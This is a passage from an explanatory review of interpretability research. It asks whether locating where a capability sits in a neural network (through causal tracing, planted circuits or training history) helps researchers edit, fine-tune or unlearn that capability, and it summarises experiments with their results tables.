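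Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps until their loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

| How the researchers kept biology out | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a finished model's internal states | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
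| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Some of this resistance may arise because the model is slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the later stages of relearning looked the same.

To measure how much of the target capability ended up outside the reserved weights, the researchers trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so training on it could update any weight. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives the *leakage*, about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower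 in larger models. The largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters, so the trend may not extend to the models people use.

Almost no Spanish remained in the weights outside the reserved region, even though they received gradients of similar length from both languages, so gradient length alone would have been misleading about where Spanish was located. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters more than their length, which would fit the cancelling gradients that Maini and colleagues saw.

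Directed training specifies which part of the network the labelled examples can change, but the model still uses the whole network to predict Spanish. Ablating a component outside that part could therefore also ruin the model's Spanish, even if the training record is correct.

### Networks built around a known circuit

A researcher can know which parts of a network compute an answer by writing the algorithm first and building the network from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Steps that act on one token become MLPs, and steps that combine information from several tokens become attention heads. Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream. In one example, an MLP marks every "x" in a string and an attention head averages the marks, which gives the fraction of letters so far that were "x". Nobody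 trained these networks, so a provenance-based method has no training history to trace.

Compiled networks are also unrealistically tidy, with most weights and activations equal to zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used them as templates for 85 trained transformers, and added one that performs a simplified version of the name task. For the 85, they matched each head or MLP in the template to one in a new network, then trained the new network with two kinds of swap:

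1. They replaced a matched component's output with its output on another input, made the same swap in the template, and penalised any difference between the two results.
2. They replaced the output of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalised any departure from the right answer.

When training used only the first kind of swap, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer. When it used both, swapping or mean-ablating those components had almost no effect. Zero-ablating them sometimes had an effect, which Gupta and colleagues say may mean that the circuits are not entirely true. The training allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, which zero ablation would remove.

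In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran standard discovery methods on 16 of these networks, including one they had added. The table gives each method's median AUROC for ranking connections, and the median share of true connections it found when its circuit could be no larger than the real one. The last column is the average circuit–model distance from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where 0 is best. Subnetwork probing trains a mask, as Slimming does.

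| Method | AUROC | True connections found | Circuit–model distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 56% | 0.043 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 58% | 0.054 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.960 | 59% | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 47% | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 36% | 0.138 |

An AUROC of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds, because true connections are rare. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the connections, which would be 15 out of 262 in a network of typical size for this test. On average, a true connection would outrank 96% of the 247 false ones, leaving about ten ranked above it. A researcher who kept only the top 15 would miss many of the true connections.

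The last two columns show that a method can reproduce the model's behaviour without finding the true circuit. Edge attribution patching found the most true connections but had the worst distance. Subnetwork probing of connections found fewer than half of them, yet its circuits behaved almost exactly like the model. This is a good reason to be careful with benchmarks on ordinary models, which have to rely on behaviour because nobody knows the true circuit.

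A circuit in this sense includes every component that helps compute the answer, whether it supplies information or passes it on. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what each of 163 components does in 84 such circuits. It uses them to test whether language models can work out each component's role, but the same descriptions could help test whether a method can distinguish components that supply information from those that pass it on.

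### How natural the planted locations are

Chang and colleagues chose neurons at random, which ordinary training does not do. Reassuringly, the mask methods were best both at finding planted sentences and at erasing passages the models had memorised naturally. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether a classifier could recognise planted weights from their statistical properties, and it did little better than guessing. The planted weights therefore look normal, but a random 5% of the weights is still not a likely place for a model to store a phone number it memorised in ordinary training.

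The *InterpBench* networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and ACDC's results on them are closer to its results on ordinary networks than its results on compiled networks are. But each network is small and performs a single task. The training also discourages self-repair, because when the researchers swap a matched component's output, the network's answer has to change exactly as the template's does, and a backup component that restored the original answer would raise the loss. The networks therefore omit one of the main reasons ablation goes wrong. A method that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a large language model, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on the larger model.

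None of these experiments used both a sensitivity-based and a provenance-based method on the same planted capability. Dankers and Titov's test on models with two known memorising layers was the closest, but its replacement layers came from a twin model rather than an earlier checkpoint.

The models from Boglioni and colleagues would suit such a test. The planted weights are public, and so are the OLMo models from before the planting. Training on ordinary text changed the other weights too, so simply comparing the weights before and after would not reveal the location. The difference would also combine the changes for all six groups of people, so a provenance-based method would have to work out which changes belonged to which group.

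## Does a location tell you where to change the network?

Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held their planted data. Researchers who work with ordinary models don't have this information, so they often check a location by changing the network there and seeing whether the behaviour changes as intended. The change may be an edit that replaces one fact with another, further training confined to the located components, or unlearning.

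A successful edit might not confirm the location, as the four-weight network shows. Setting r to 0.3 makes the output y equal 0.3, and so does setting a and b to 0.15 each, but only the second edit alters the weights that fine-tuning changed to create the capability.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they calculated a causal-tracing score for every layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then wrote a false answer into the model with ROME, a method that alters one MLP matrix in one layer, and repeated this at nine different layers. They measured success as

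rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

If a fact is easiest to overwrite where the model stores it, layers with high tracing scores should also have high rewrite scores. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score:

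| Information given to the regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone could exaggerate the failure of tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the others.

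Further experiments left more room. Hase and colleagues added three editing methods and four new editing problems:

- making the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject;
- making the true answer less likely;
- making the true answer more likely;
- making the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing score never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The match was best for the last problem, which reproduces the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly, but tracing still added only about 3 points there.

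Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows where the model's internal states carry a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing was also useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

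This reply is reasonable, but it makes a location harder to validate. If we learn different things from tracing and editing, a successful edit is not evidence that tracing found the right place, and many earlier studies had used edits as such evidence.

### Editing at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a case where the evidence from editing looked strong. An existing method makes a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. It uses probes to find the heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds to each head's output the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch applied the method to Alpaca-7B on questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They also edited 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way, and the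 located heads did much better than the random sets.

The comparison was unfair, however, because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and what to add to them. If a probe could barely tell true from false using a head's activations, the edit to that head was also poor. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the located heads this way worked about as well as training edits for every head, and editing random sets often worked just as well.

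Sixteen heads may be enough to produce almost any behaviour, wherever they are in the model. To test this, Wang and Veitch optimised edits for 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. For five of the 24, editing that head alone worked as well as training on every head, and none of the five had a high probe score. If the sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 heads in the model would work as well, so a successful edit at one of them hardly shows that truthfulness is located there.

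The choice of head still mattered, since 19 of the 24 did not do as well. The located heads also kept a small advantage on a multiple-choice version of the test, which measures the probability of fixed answers instead of what the model writes. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit on its own provides "little to no evidence" of location. Comparing the located heads with random ones helps only if the researcher has searched equally hard for a good edit at both. They located the heads with probes, so the experiment does not directly test locations found by ablation or from training history, which would need the same control.

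### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

An edit happens once, but fine-tuning changes a network over thousands of steps, so a location measured at the start may be out of date by the end. Some fine-tuning methods still rely on that initial measurement. They find the components that matter for a task and train only those, in the hope of improving performance on the task without damaging other abilities.

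Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption by tracking circuits through the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The five main tasks were arithmetic, Boolean logic, film-review sentiment, choosing "he" or "she", and working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. In each run, the researchers also trained the model on elementary science questions so that it would keep its ability to answer them. They extracted the circuit for the task at 20 points in each of ten epochs. Their components were individual weight matrices, such as one head's query weights. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they used

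circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect now − effect before fine-tuning|

Suppose two connections have effects of 0.9 and 0.1 before training and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, even if the model does the task equally well at both times.

The circuits moved in every task, and the attention parts generally moved more than the MLP parts. These are the distances for four further tasks in Mistral-7B, in units of 0.00001:

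| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated name) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Factual completion (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Factual completion (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues describe the first two tasks as skills, which depend mostly on attention, and the other two as knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. The difference between attention and MLPs doesn't hold on every task, since the MLP parts moved slightly more on the "he" or "she" task (0.95 compared with 0.89). The attention parts also varied more between circuits extracted from different samples of the data at the same point in training, so some of their apparent movement may be measurement noise.

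For three tasks, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 500 examples that it already answered correctly. Its circuits still changed, and accuracy fell by 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

The researchers then compared three ways of fine-tuning: training all the components, training only the 800 in the original circuit, and training 800 random ones with the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both restricted methods did better than training everything, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Across runs with 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% for located components and from 72% to 75% for random ones. The improvement seems to have come from training fewer components rather than from choosing them by importance.

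Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the original circuit omits components that training would have brought into use, so freezing them hinders training. They report that located components outperformed random ones when the circuit was large enough to include more of these. But at the best size, 3,000 to 3,500 components, the circuit covered nearly 80% of the total, so it did little to narrow down where to change the network.

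Other studies report that localisation helps. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because those studies mostly test factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. To check, they had a model unlearn either hazardous biology or induction. In the table, forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the target task, and retention is accuracy on the science questions.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
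|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (WMDP-Bio) | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology (WMDP-Bio) | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology (WMDP-Bio) | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The located components beat the random ones by 0.020 on biology and only 0.003 on induction, as the explanation predicts. But both differences are small, and neither test could have shown a much larger one. The biology questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score 0.75 on forgetting. Two tasks are also too few to show that the difference between knowledge and skill explains the results.

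A further experiment more directly supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and extracted the circuit from the fine-tuned model. They then went back to the original weights and trained only the components in that later circuit. Accuracy improved substantially on both arithmetic and the science questions.

This cannot be used in practice, because the later circuit does not exist until the training run it is supposed to guide has finished. A developer would have to predict the circuit, and Chen and colleagues suggest doing so with gradients, which show where training is about to push the weights. On arithmetic, circuits found with edge attribution patching, a gradient method, moved less (1.27) than circuits found with trained masks (1.55). But accuracy was 73% with edge attribution patching and 74% with trained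 masks, so less movement did not produce a better model.

Three of the researchers have since moved away from localisation. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that training only task-relevant parts can't fully protect a model's general abilities. A model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the same weights affect many features at once. They instead propose a training loss that limits how far the model's internal states drift towards competing tokens. Across 14 fine-tuning tasks, this loss outperformed representative methods of several kinds, including localisation, on both the target tasks and general abilities.

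### Removing a fact where the model looks it up

Research on unlearning has reached conflicting conclusions about localisation. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that change only selected weights. Their results led them to reject the assumption behind these methods that finding and modifying particular weights effectively removes unwanted knowledge. But Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) report strong results from combining existing unlearning algorithms with their own method for choosing weights, which they developed from research on memorisation.

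Some of the disagreement may arise because different methods find components with different roles. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared two ways of locating facts about which sport an athlete plays. The first used causal tracing and attribution patching, which score a component by its effect on the output. For the second, they looked for the layers where the model retrieves the fact by training probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer. They chose the MLPs in the early layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, and they call these MLPs the fact-lookup mechanism. Later components extract the sport from the residual stream and turn it into an answer.

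A probe is less useful for facts that don't fall into a few categories, so for those Guo and colleagues used path patching in two steps. They first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components. Neither procedure uses training history, but like weight patching, both are meant to separate source components from routing components.

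The researchers then trained only the selected components to unlearn the sport of every basketball player, while keeping what the model knew about other athletes. Both kinds of location, and the random one, contained the same number of weights. All the figures are accuracies:

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
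|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After training on the parts located by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport for the original prompt but still chose it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. The training had changed how the model answered one kind of question but left the fact available for others. Training the fact-lookup layers suppressed the answer in both formats.

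Training the whole model did nearly as well, though, and lowered general-knowledge scores by only about two points. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output than it is for the need to find the lookup layers. The multiple-choice result of 11% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid answering "basketball" rather than merely forgotten the answer.

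### Disabling a capability and removing it

A low score after unlearning can mean that the model has lost the information or only that it no longer uses it. The version of the toy network that averages its two sources, y = r × (a + b) / 2, shows the difference. Setting r to 0 gives y = 0, but a and b are still 1, so restoring r brings the capability back at once. Setting a and b to 0 also gives y = 0, but then no value of r restores the capability.

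Relearning tests are meant to distinguish these cases by training the altered model again and measuring how much returns. A model retrained on the same facts it was supposed to forget may just learn them again, so Guo and colleagues used a design that Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024. They edited the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained it on the correct sports of half of them and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport should not reveal another's, so if the model also gives the correct sports for the other half, the information was probably still in the model.

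As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information returned after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the causal-tracing edits, probes could also still read the original sport from some early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. But in the paper's appendix, edits to the whole model, to all the MLPs and even to random components were competitive with edits to the lookup layers in the relearning test. The clearest finding is again that output-based locations were a poor choice.

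*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why ordinary unlearning tends to disable a capability without removing it. In the toy network, the gradient of y with respect to a is r/2. Once unlearning has broken the route by reducing r to 0, this gradient is also 0 and no longer changes a. The same is true of b, so both source components survive.

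To get around this, Sondej and colleagues periodically copy the model and train the copy to recover the unwanted capability. They calculate the unlearning gradient in the copy, where the route works again, and apply it to the original model. They also skip any weight update that would harm performance on the text they want to preserve, judging by the sign of that text's gradient. This filter accounted for most of the improvement over the best previous method.

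The rule in effect chooses a new location at every step, and the location isn't small. When the researchers instead tuned the share of weights to update, the best share was about half.

Sondej and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing what to remove, using Pythia-14M and its ability to predict Python code. They judged each method by how high the loss on Python remained after relearning, and rejected any attempt that damaged the prediction of ordinary text too much. The first method disabled the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text. The second disabled individual weights, scoring each by the product of the activations before and after it. Disabling weights worked "dramatically better" than disabling neurons, and gradient-based unlearning worked better than either. The experiments were small, and they tested most of the methods in isolation, so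 a combination might do better.

Sondej and colleagues also tested a variant that relates to the problem of outdated circuits. They calculated the unlearning gradients once, in the original model, and kept using them. At first this worked about as well as repeatedly training a copy, but the gradients later became too outdated to help.

A model can also resist relearning while still storing the information. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron outputs v × max(0, w), where v = 5 stores something the model learned. If unlearning moves w from 1 to −1, the output and the gradients for both v and w become 0, so relearning can't reactivate the neuron even though v is unchanged. Sondej and colleagues found that the best weights to train were those that can switch MLP neurons off, and they think this is probably because inactive neurons no longer receive gradients. Their method may therefore work partly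 by making information hard for gradient descent to recover. They note that a test on separate facts, like the one with athletes, would help determine whether the method removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover.

### Choosing the place from the history of training

Provenance is more naturally used for unlearning than for teaching a model something new, which has no training history to consult. A developer who wants to remove something can, at least in principle, consult a record of how the model learned it, because that training has already happened.

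Two experiments come close to testing this. In one, Eichin and colleagues removed memorised passages from Pythia-1B, choosing which weights to change by their influence during training. They could therefore use the training history to find an effective place to intervene in an ordinary model, though those weights may provide access to the memories rather than store them.

The other experiment used the planted personal details from Boglioni and colleagues. Their method that is given the true location raises the loss on the people the model should forget and lowers it on the people it should remember. It changes only the 15% of weights that training was allowed to use for the people to be forgotten, so the history of training determines exactly which weights to edit in this case.

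To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer questions about a separate set of invented people. They then prompted it 200 times about each of 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten and counted those whose details leaked at least once. The method with the true location leaked the fewest people's email addresses, followed by SimNPO, which does not locate anything before it trains. AlphaEdit, which edits layers suggested by earlier causal tracing, and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose parts of the network, both leaked many more, so locating first was better than not locating only when the location was right.

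This is the most encouraging result for provenance, but it has limits beyond the lack of any advantage for phone and licence numbers. The four methods differ in how they unlearn as well as where, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Applying the same simple method to a random 15% of the weights would be a cleaner test. Boglioni and colleagues also knew the location from their own design, whereas a developer with an ordinary model would have to infer it from checkpoints or gradients. They suggest that when training data are sensitive, it may be better to confine what the model memorises to chosen weights from the start, as gradient routing does.

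Even when a location is correct, removing the capability there may damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, removing the target knowledge did less damage to other knowledge in models whose representations of the two overlapped less. So when unlearning harms other abilities, the researcher may have chosen the wrong weights, or the model may have no set of weights used only for the target.
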